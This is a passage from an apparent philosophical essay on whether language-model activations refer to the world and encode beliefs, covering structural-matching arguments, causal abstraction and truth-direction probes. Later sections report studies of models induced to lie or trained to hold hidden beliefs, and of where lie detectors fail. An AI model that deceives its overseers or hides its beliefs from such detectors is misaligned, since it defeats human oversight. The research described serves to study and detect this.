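Søgaard claims evidence only for what he calls weak reference, which is reference to things as represented elsewhere, such as in an image model's activations. Strong reference would be reference to the world itself. The weak claim leaves much of the original question open, because a match between a language model and an image model relates two sets of activations without settling what either set is about.

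One of his main arguments is that translation between word spaces would be impossible if language models had learned only how words relate to one another. Researchers have lined up the word spaces of two languages without using any paired words and read a bilingual dictionary off the result. But the dictionary only pairs English words with French ones, and similar patterns of relations among the words of each language might be enough to produce it. Harnad's learner could have such a dictionary and still not know what any of the words stand for.

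### A map and its mirror image

Four French cities illustrate what a pattern of distances can and cannot establish. Their positions are rounded and given in kilometres from Paris, with negative numbers for west and south.

| City | East | North | East, in mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marseille | 230 | −620 | −230 |
| Bordeaux | −220 | −450 | 220 |
| Strasbourg | 400 | −30 | −400 |

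Suppose that the distances between a model's activations for the four names were exactly proportional to the distances between the cities, a far better match than any real study has found. The distance between two cities is

√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

and changing the sign of every x leaves the squares as they were. The activations therefore fit the mirror image as well as they fit the true map. On the mirrored reading, the state for "Strasbourg" stands for a spot in Brittany. Adding thousands of cities would not help, because a reflection preserves every distance.

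If we require the states to stand for these four cities, and not for arbitrary spots on the ground, the distances determine which state stands for which city. All six distances are different, so of the 24 ways to pair the four states with the four cities, only the correct one preserves them all. But we have to assume beforehand that the states stand for cities and that distance between states stands for distance in kilometres.

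The match also has to be close. With Marseille and Bordeaux swapped, the ranking of the six distances between the four cities still agrees with the true ranking on 11 of 15 comparisons, a Kendall's τ of 0.47. BERT's best score for colours, with the right pairing, was 0.24. The colour study had many more comparisons because it used 18 words, so a low score means more there than it would for four cities. But BERT beat shuffled colours, which is easier than beating every wrong pairing.

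### Newman's and Putnam's objections

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts, and not what those parts or relations are in themselves. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about the physical world.

His reasoning applies directly to activations. Take the four activations from the example and any four coins, and pair them off at random. Call two coins "close" just when their paired activations are close. In logic a relation is only a set of pairs, so this relation among the coins exists whether or not anyone has a use for it. If R is the relation among the activations and f is the pairing, the new relation is

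R′ = {(f(a), f(b)) : (a, b) is in R}

and the coins now have exactly the structure of the activations. One can do the same with any set that has the right number of members. To say that some relation among the coins matches the activations is therefore to say only that there are enough coins.

Hilary Putnam's model-theoretic argument, from the late 1970s, reaches a similar result for language. It supposes that we know which sentences are true and asks whether this fixes what the words refer to. A simple version runs as follows:

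1. Start with the usual reading, on which "Paris" refers to Paris and "is the capital of France" applies to Paris.
2. Swap the two cities, so that "Paris" refers to Marseille and "Marseille" to Paris.
3. Adjust every other expression to fit. "Is the capital of France" now applies to the city that has traded places with the capital, which is Marseille. "Lies north of" holds between two things just when the things they replaced used to stand in that relation.
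4. Every true sentence is still true and every false one still false. "Paris is the capital of France" now means that Marseille has traded places with the capital, and it has.

Even a model that completed every sentence truthfully would fit both readings. Adding "Strasbourg lies east of Paris" to the mirrored map would not rule out the mirrored reading, because one can also read "east" as west.

The argument also applies to human language, so a sceptic who uses it to deny that a model's words refer must explain why ours do. Most philosophers have concluded that people do refer, and that something besides true sentences and structure makes this possible. The question is then whether language models have it too.

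### Untrained networks that fit an algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that interventions escape Newman's problem only if researchers limit how they read the activations. Without such limits, the problem remains even though interventions test what a network does and not just how its states are arranged.

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers choose a reversible function, called the alignment map, that turns a layer's activation into a new list of numbers, and they assign part of the list to each variable in the algorithm. They then run the network on two inputs, replace one variable's part of the list from the first run with the same part from the second, convert the list back into an activation and let the network finish the first run. The test succeeds if the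 network's output is what the algorithm would produce after the same replacement.

In one task, a text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends "Kristi gave it to", and the right continuation is "Juana". One algorithm for this task uses a single inner variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, of which only the larger ones learned the task. When they used a flexible nonlinear map to match the algorithm to the networks' internal states, it fitted networks of every size with random, untrained weights in 100% of the tests.

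They also proved that if a network solves a task, any algorithm for the task fits the network under some map. The proof assumes that every layer gives different inputs different activations and that each layer has some activation leading to each possible output, along with two further mild assumptions. Roughly, each activation identifies the input the network received, so an unrestricted map can itself compute the algorithm's variables. After a swap, the map can produce an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so the evidence about untrained networks comes from the experiments.

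Just as Newman was free to define a relation among the coins, a researcher with an unrestricted map is free to define what counts as the value of a variable. A match then depends mostly on having enough distinct states. The second premise of the argument about content, that the model uses the information, therefore needs a limit on the maps as well as a successful intervention. Nanda and colleagues' Othello edits meet this requirement well because they added one fixed direction for each square.

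Two of the results show that the problem is less severe in practice than in theory. Even the flexible maps failed to fit an algorithm that copies part of its input, apparently because they were too small. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps for the Juana task on names the maps had not been trained on, accuracy was low. A map is therefore better evidence if it also works on new cases.

### Limits on maps and relations

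One possible remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In the Juana task, linear maps fit almost perfectly only after the 410-million-weight model had finished training, and their fit roughly tracked how well the model did the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. Some networks store information nonlinearly, and a linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the network did, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. They advise deciding case by case which maps to allow.

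Requiring the map to be simple deals with the coins and the untrained networks, but it helps much less in deciding what a state is about. Li and colleagues' maps from pictures to words could not stretch the space, but they could reflect it, so they would allow the mirrored France. A linear map can also connect activations with patterns of word use as easily as with colours.

Another remedy is to limit which relations count. Replying to Putnam in 1984, David Lewis proposed that some properties and relations are more natural than others, and that words refer to the natural ones unless something rules this out. Being 400 kilometres apart is a natural relation, but being paired with close activations is not. This excludes the coins, and it makes reference depend on how the world is divided up rather than on what a speaker believes about it.

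Søgaard gives Newman a similar answer. He says that the match is not trivial because the measure of similarity is fixed (cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two activations), because models match the world only approximately, and because a world model's relations have to be interpretable, such as distance in space or being a kind of something. The last reason is the strongest. Fixing the measure settles the relation among the activations, but Newman's objection depends on being free to choose the relation among the things they are matched with. Allowing approximate matches admits more candidates than requiring exact ones.

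Requiring relations to be interpretable excludes the coins. But if a relation qualifies because people recognise it, the content depends partly on those people, and the sceptic can still call it derived. Lewis's natural relations avoid this problem. Yet occurring in the same sentence is also a fairly natural relation, and it is the one that pre-training exposes a model to most directly. Naturalness can therefore exclude the coins without settling whether a state is about colours or colour words.

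### Structure that a system exploits

Shea's 2018 account, which Williams applies to language models, is based on what a structure does for the system that has it. Its standard example is a set of cells in the hippocampus, a part of the rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places excite one another strongly. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find a short way to a goal. The match between cells and places then helps explain why the rat gets there.

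A match must pass two tests to count as exploited. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relation among its own states. Neurons differ in colour, and someone could find a pattern in their hues that matches something nearby, but nothing in the brain responds to colour. Second, the match must help to explain the system's success. Williams imagines that distances between states in a frog's brain happen to mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain uses those distances, the asteroids have no bearing on whether the frog catches a fly.

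These tests rightly rule out Newman's coins, because an arbitrary relation among coins makes no difference to what a system achieves. They can also rule out reading a rat's internal map as the mirror image of its surroundings. A rat that found its food because of where things are would not have found it if the layout had been mirrored.

There is better evidence that language models are sensitive to relations between their activations than that matching structure explains their success. Williams describes an experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that some models answer questions about capitals by adding a particular list of numbers to an activation. The list that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" also turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but where it worked, a relation between activations determined the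 answer.

Success is harder to assess because people can describe a model's task in two ways. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and most people have not heard yet. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. On Shea's account, the processes that shaped the model determine which description is right.

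In text, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to match either the actual capitals or these patterns in text more closely, and seeing which change helps the model more. For a model that has had only pre-training, "helps" would have to mean predicting text better. Chen and colleagues' experiment with the coordinates of cities varied only the match with real locations, and it scored the models on true answers rather than on how well they predicted text.

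Søgaard thinks the evidence is already sufficient. He points out that models rely on relations between activations when they draw inferences, and that models tend to perform better when their structure is more similar to that of a knowledge base or of models of other languages. But a better model is likely to match both the world and the text more closely, so comparing models cannot show which match explains the better performance, though changing one model in two different ways could.

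He also reports an objection to the account by Frances Egan. Shea requires that a match explain success directly, not by way of some other match. Egan argues that whether an explanation is direct depends partly on what we find simple, and that our preferences shouldn't determine what an animal's brain state is about. This matters more for text-trained models than for rats. A model's match with word patterns and its match with the world both predict much of what it does, so our preference for one explanation could decide what its states are about.

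### A few causal links as anchors

Structure may not have to fix reference by itself. If something else ties a few states to things, the arrangement could settle what the other states are about. In the example of the French cities, tying the state for "Paris" to Paris stops the map from sliding, though it can still rotate or flip. Tying "Marseille" to Marseille leaves one alternative, a reflection across the line between the two cities, which puts Bordeaux near Lucerne in Switzerland. Tying "Strasbourg" to Strasbourg rules out the reflection. On a flat map with exact distances, links to three cities that don't lie on one line are enough to place any number of others.

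This also fits Patel and Pavlick's finding that a few examples helped GPT-3 extend words to new colours and directions. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, take this as a sign that the model already had the right relations. But real structures are much less exact than the example, so they need more anchors. Li and colleagues, for instance, used 297 linked pairs for pictures and words.

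This reply gives up the claim that structure is sufficient. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (2023), a conference abstract about Søgaard's proposal, objects that the methods for aligning two spaces introduce "semantic contamination". The objection is fair when people choose the linked pairs, because those pairs already contain the connection that the structure was supposed to provide. But it does not show that the finished system lacks reference, since children also learn some words from people who point at things.

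Putnam objected to the view that causes tie words to things. "Causes" is a word too, he argued, so one can reinterpret it along with the others. Lewis's reply seems right. The view is that causal links themselves fix reference, not a theory containing the word "cause", so reinterpreting the word doesn't change the links.

The links to the world still have to be found for a model trained only on text. Søgaard now thinks that different words may need different accounts of reference. Structure suits colour words, while a history of use among speakers more naturally explains what proper names refer to. On that view, even a perfect map inside a model would not be the main reason its word "Paris" refers to Paris. Colour words are better candidates because the space of colours is asymmetric. The most vivid yellows are light and the most vivid blues are dark, so a mapping that swapped yellow and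 blue would not fit exactly. A text-trained model would need to match the colour space much more closely than BERT does for that difference to settle which colours its words refer to.

### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill instead conclude that meaning does not require reference. They adopt conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts. "Postage stamp" gets its meaning from its connections with payment, letters and delivery. People would still recognise stamps as stamps if a country made them of glass or ants used scented ones. "Justice" has no obvious object to refer to, and "perpetual motion machine" cannot have one, but both mean something. On this view, reference is an optional part of a concept's role.

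On this view, interpretability results are evidence about meaning without a further premise connecting states to the world. Piantadosi and Hill say that we can tell what a system means only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not from its architecture, training data or objective. They also argue that a learner can infer people's concepts from text because those concepts shaped what people wrote, much as one can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements.

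The examples support the claim that meaning is more than reference better than the claim that meaning doesn't need reference. Nobody has considered every possible stamp, so knowing the word can't consist in knowing a list of stamps. But a rule such as "something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered" determines which things count, including the glass ones, because "letter" and "pay" already apply to things. If every word gets its meaning only from other words, the learner has the same problem as in Harnad's dictionary example. Coelho Mollo and Millière call connections among words relational grounding and distinguish it from referential grounding, which connects a representation to things outside language.

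Piantadosi and Hill partly anticipate this when they say that having the right relationships allows one to determine the reference. Newman's and Putnam's arguments are objections to that claim. If relations alone are meant to determine reference, all the difficulties above apply. Otherwise, a model may have meaning in Piantadosi and Hill's sense and still have no state that is right or wrong about Paris. That would be a real result about language models, but not the one the argument about content was meant to establish.

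Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed another objection to theories of this kind in the early 1990s. If a concept's meaning consists in all its relations, any difference in belief changes it, and no two people or models mean the same thing. Piantadosi and Hill accept that concepts change gradually. They say people had a concept of water before they discovered its chemical composition, and the discovery enriched it. This reply works if similar roles are enough for communication. Methods such as representational similarity analysis give some idea of how similar two sets of relations are, but how similar they must be remains an open question.

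In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the physicist Joo Yull Rhee tries to keep both the network of relations and the link to the world. Rhee objects to thinking of reference as a single hook between a word and an object. On Rhee's account, speakers have a "referential profile" for a word, a set of abilities that includes telling its object from others, drawing inferences about it and accepting corrections. One person may think of Paris through the Louvre and another through a childhood trip, but they can talk about the same city because their profiles overlap enough. Because the amount of overlap varies, reference could come in degrees.

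Rhee holds that training can turn the traces that these profiles leave in text into stable numerical patterns. A model that connects the Louvre with Paris and not Berlin, and that distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas, has picked up part of the profile. Any reference it has is derivative, because it comes from people who have dealt with the city. This describes well how a model might select the right Paris in context. But Putnam's swap would leave all these verbal abilities intact, as long as "Louvre" and "Texas" were reinterpreted along with "Paris". On Rhee's account, the swap is ruled out by the history that runs from the city through the people who wrote about it to the training text, and without that history the profile would not be a profile of Paris.

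## Directions that separate true statements from false ones

Someone who believes that Marseille lies north of Paris is mistaken because of where the two cities are. Beliefs can be right or wrong in this way, but Millière and Buckner pointed out that an activation might carry information and affect the output without being right or wrong about anything. A state that tracked the truth of statements on many different subjects would look much more like belief. If it marked "Marseille lies north of Paris" as true, it would be natural to say that the model had made a mistake.

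Researchers have therefore looked for a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. They also have a practical motive, because such a direction could show when a model's output contradicts information the model has.

### A direction found without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to find the direction without telling the probe which statements are true, since people can't supply labels for questions they can't answer. The method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct when a yes-no question has a clear answer.

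They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model processes both texts, which gives two activations, x⁺ and x⁻. These differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one is true and the other false. To remove the difference in wording, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe p then turns each activation into a probability that the text is true. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

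[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes one of the probabilities towards 0. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction corresponds to true statements. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one, though they describe a way to identify the true end without labels.

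Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels scored 83.7%. The researchers also tried to induce wrong answers by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA stayed about the same, going from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is good evidence, though from a single model, that activations can encode the right answer when the output is wrong.

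### Other features with the same loss

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features of a language model other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, on any basis at all, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Now set

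p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The theorem is a small-scale version of Newman's objection, because consistency under negation is a structural condition that far too many things satisfy.

The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The probe was supposed to tell whether a review was positive. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, its accuracy fell to chance, 50%. In many training runs, it separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly instead.

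In a more realistic version, the prompt contained the opinion of a character called Alice, again assigned at random. The probe predicted Alice's opinion and not the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it may instead have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the answer. In a further test, Alice answered correctly on every topic except companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the training runs produced a probe that gave the same answers as Alice, including the wrong ones.

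Farquhar and colleagues also found that a standard technique that picks out the direction of greatest variation, and ignores consistency, made mostly the same predictions as contrast-consistent search. The search probably finds whatever difference between the two versions of a question is most prominent once the wording has been averaged out. In many datasets that difference is whether the answer is correct, which would explain Burns and colleagues' scores. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that further consistency conditions would solve the problem, because features that represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people help a model predict internet text. Those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

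### Labelled statements and the word "not"

Labels remove some of this freedom because they mark which statements are true. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on a subject they had left out. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for a version of LLaMA with 33 billion weights. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, a subject left out of their training.

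Then they negated the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. They trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. The new probes scored only 53% to 60% on the negated facts. The results on companies were much the same.

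A probe that ignored the word "not" would give a negated statement the same verdict as the original and be right about 18% of the time. The probes scored between that and chance, so they do not seem to have ignored negation completely. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere. They also report that Burns and colleagues' method fails to generalise in basic ways.

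A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect close association between words. "Beijing" and "China" are as closely associated in the false sentence "Beijing is not in China" as in the true sentence "Beijing is in China". Training a probe only on sentences without "not" therefore can't separate association from truth.

### The difference between two averages

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggested the association explanation and designed their data to distinguish association from truth. They wrote simple statements about which country a city is in, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger, then added negated statements and statements joined with "and" or "or". They studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

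They first located activations that affect whether the model calls a statement true. They gave the model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran it again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", copied activations one at a time from the second run into the first, and checked whether TRUE became more likely. One group of activations that had this effect was at the last word of the statement and the full stop, before the model had to answer, and they placed their probes there.

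Their probe needs no training in the usual sense. If μ⁺ is the average activation for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones, the direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

and the probability that a statement with activation x is true is σ(θᵀx). Here σ squeezes the weighted sum θᵀx into the range from 0 to 1. (The averages are taken after centring the data on zero.) A conventionally trained linear probe tilts its direction to get round other features that happen to overlap with truth. That can improve its classifications but may move it off the direction the model uses.

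Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish translations correctly in the two larger models. The two sets share no subject matter, and hardly anyone writes sentences such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", so word associations probably don't explain the result. Transfer was poorer in the smallest model. True and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 13-billion-weight model, but along the same direction in the 70-billion-weight model. Marks and Tegmark infer that larger models represent more general concepts.

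They also checked whether the direction only separates likely text from unlikely text. True negated statements tend to be unlikely. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. For negated statements about translations, the correlation between truth and the probability the largest model assigned was −0.89. The researchers trained a probe on random passages that ended in either a very likely or an unlikely word. Where true statements tended to be less likely than false ones, this probe did worse than chance at telling them apart. So the models contain information relevant to truth beyond how plausible a text is.

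They added θ to the activations at the end of false translations and subtracted it at the end of true ones, then checked whether the model labelled the statement TRUE or FALSE. In the table, a score of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

| Data that supplied the direction | Method | False to true, 13B | True to false, 13B | False to true, 70B | True to false, 70B |
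|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, with negations | Conventional probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Number comparisons, both kinds | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction computed from sentences about cities thus changed the models' verdicts on Spanish vocabulary, which is much better evidence of a shared feature than accuracy alone. However, the direction in the last row came from text that was neither true nor false, and it still made the models treat false translations as true almost as well as the best of the other directions did. Marks and Tegmark list this among the results they cannot explain, but suggest that truth and likelihood are hard to separate on the statements they edited, where the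 two had a correlation of 0.95. If so, the interventions do not distinguish truth from likelihood, and the evidence against likelihood comes from the probes. Editing the negated translations would have been a better test.

### Transfer across layers, tasks, prompts and models

Later work has found that transfer depends on where and how one probes the model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of four models and gave the fullest results for Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. In that model, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false sentences of that kind almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. Between the fourth and tenth layers, though, they classified nearly all negated sentences backwards. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both kinds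 of sentence well.

Their explanation builds on a 2024 proposal by Bürger and colleagues, who found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that reverses when the sentence contains "not". At the seventh layer, the reversing direction accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At the twelfth layer, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounts for about a third. In later layers, the general direction accounts for the larger share. The model seems to process something like association first and something more like truth later.

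This does not fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed the last layers of their model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which tested models from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B, suggests another explanation, that whether a probe still works on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues report that the study's probes transferred well across simple logical changes to a statement but less well to harder question sets.

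Poulis and colleagues suspected that difficulty was part of the problem. They varied the number of steps needed to check a statement, from "The city of Paris is in France" to "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" and "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". Truth became decodable much later in the network for arithmetic and for counting more than two cities than it did for simple facts. Transfer between tasks fell sharply once statements took more than a few steps to check. They conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model can recall the answer.

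Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction, and sometimes made it transfer better between factual tasks. Poulis and colleagues cite two related studies. In a 2025 study by Schouten and colleagues, adding a premise before a statement could change whether the probe classified it as true. That need not be a defect, since people may also change their opinions when they get new information. A 2026 study by Ying and colleagues found limits on transfer between empirical, logical and fictional truth.

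Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested whether detectors can tell when a model's output contradicts what it believes. The study covered 31 models with between two billion and a trillion weights, and compared two probes on activations, a classifier based on the model's output probabilities, and a judge that read the model's written reasoning. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. Both probes and the probability classifier did much worse on 13 models that developers had trained to hold hidden beliefs, which Cooney had verified in the models' written reasoning. The judge still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5, but partly because the study had selected beliefs that show up in written reasoning.

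A probe can do well at detecting prompted lies by picking up other effects of the prompt, such as pressure to lie, so good results on these tests are weak evidence that it detects what a model believes. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about models' beliefs.

### Four readings of a truth direction

A direction that separates true from false statements in every dataset tried so far could be tracking truth, what the author of the text would assert, what people commonly believe, or which words are likely to come next. Most test sentences can't distinguish these possibilities. For example, "Paris is in France" is true, nearly everyone believes it, almost any author would assert it, and "France" is the likely last word.

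"Bats are blind" is more useful. It is false, but suppose that most people believe it. The four readings then come apart across three settings:

| Setting and sentence | True | The author would assert it | Commonly believed | Likely wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diary of a man who trusts every proverb: "Bats are blind" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zoologist's list of visitors' mistakes: "Bats are blind" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
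| The same list: "Bats are sightless" | No | No | Yes | No |

The columns all differ, so a probe's outputs on these three sentences would show which reading fits the probe best, as long as the model has the information that bats can see.

The easiest reading to test is that the direction tracks how likely a statement's wording is, and Marks and Tegmark's negated statements count strongly against it. The reading that the direction tracks what the author believes has been tested less thoroughly. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the characters' falsehoods reliably, particularly when sorting correct from incorrect answers given under the same character prompt. These failures count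 against reading such probes as tracking truth, but they do not by themselves show that the probes followed the characters' beliefs.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give a reason to think that truth and authorship are connected. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. A network that distinguishes the two kinds of text will therefore predict the rest of a text better. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this property. It first memorised individual facts and only much later developed a direction that separated true statements from false ones, which then improved its predictions. Experiments on pre-trained language models supported the same pattern.

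If large models work this way, the direction is useful because it helps to predict what an author will write next. But a model can detect that an author is unreliable only by comparing the author's statements with something else, which in the artificial network is the facts it has memorised. So the direction may track truth, or at least agreement with memorised facts, because that indicates how reliable the author is.

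A model trained on ordinary text, however, memorises whatever people have written often enough, including common opinion. Marks and Tegmark admit that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe. Tests with popular misconceptions would help. Farquhar and colleagues used a set of questions that invite such misconceptions, and found that label-free probes on Chinchilla did poorly with an ordinary prompt but better when the prompt asked for literal answers about the real world that avoided common myths. If the probes were detecting what the model itself represents as true, that instruction should have made little difference.

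Arithmetic can help test whether a direction tracks truth or common opinion, because people have no opinion about whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) is 13 until they work it out. If a direction found with statements about cities also separated true sums like this from false ones, common opinion would be unlikely to explain it. However, Poulis and colleagues found truth directions least reliable on such sums. Even a successful test would not separate truth from the best opinion of the time, because researchers label statements according to what they believe. That would require cases in which experts later turned out to be wrong.

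### Standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for whether a truth direction counts as a belief, which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and they think it is more useful to call a state belief-like the more fully it meets them.

The accuracy standard requires decoded beliefs to be mostly true on subjects where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein set this standard because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well. They compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts with obvious matters such as whether there are chairs in the room. Truth directions do well by this standard on simple facts. But truth, scientific consensus and popular opinion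 agree on obvious matters, so accuracy there cannot show which of them a direction tracks.

Coherent beliefs fit together logically and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. Someone who believes that the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers can check coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state should not mark it as both even and odd. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed this standard on negation, while the later layers of newer models come much closer to meeting it. Coherence is also too weak a standard by itself, for the reason Farquhar and colleagues proved.

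A state is uniform if one method of decoding it works across subjects. Researchers could then use that method to read a model's beliefs about questions whose answers they don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein count the separate directions for affirmative and negated statements as weak evidence against uniformity. They would accept a belief about a complicated sentence appearing at a later layer, if researchers could predict where to look. The fact that arithmetic appears at later layers in Poulis and colleagues' experiments therefore counts less against uniformity than the poor transfer does.

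Evidence that models use these directions as beliefs is the thinnest. In Marks and Tegmark's interventions, the model only had to label a statement TRUE or FALSE, but a belief should affect other behaviour too. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, then asks the model what to take out into the rain. If the state works as a belief, the model should become less likely to choose an umbrella over a newspaper. Running this test on belief in general requires knowing more about what the model is doing than running it on grammar does, because a deceptive model and a truthful one both do better with accurate beliefs but produce different text.

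A sceptic who asks for intrinsic content may object that some of these standards depend partly on researchers. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and say that what counts as uniform may change as methods improve. It would be odd if a state's content changed because someone invented a better probe. The objection does not affect Herrmann and Levinstein's own project, which is to say when it is helpful to describe a model as having beliefs.

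David Chalmers (2025) sets a more ambitious goal in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that researchers need to identify the propositions a system represents as well as its active concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers also need to identify the system's attitude to a proposition, since the same proposition can be a goal, a belief or something supposed for the sake of argument. His measure of success is thought logging, a running record of all a system's most relevant attitudes.

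A truth probe covers very little of this. Researchers have to supply a sentence, and the probe classifies it as true or false. The result doesn't show what else the model may be representing at the time, or whether the model believes the sentence, supposes it for an argument or represents it as a character's view. Chalmers, however, allows "generalized" attitudes that require no mind, so a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have a goal of 70. A thermostat would rate poorly by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, since its one representation doesn't combine logically with others.

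Even a direction that met all these standards would not settle what the model's sentences are about, a question of reference that Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately set aside. A truth probe relies on labels for sentences as people already understand them. A perfect truth direction would show which sentences are true, but Putnam's reading of "Paris" as referring to Marseille keeps all of those sentences true, so the probe's results could not rule it out. Anyone who takes the direction to be a belief about Paris therefore needs something besides those results to connect the word with the city, such as a history of fine-tuning for accurate answers.

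## Whether training gives internal states the job of tracking the world

Fine-tuning for accurate answers might give a model's states the job of tracking the world, which the truth probes could not establish. On teleosemantic theories, the content of a state depends on what selection or training shaped it to do. Determining that content therefore requires knowing how the model came to have the state, as well as what information the state carries and what it causes now. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this idea to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, whose published version appeared in February 2026. They argue that training can give a text-trained model's states the function of carrying information about the world, and that states with this function are about the world whether or not anyone interprets them.

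### Why a frog can make a mistake

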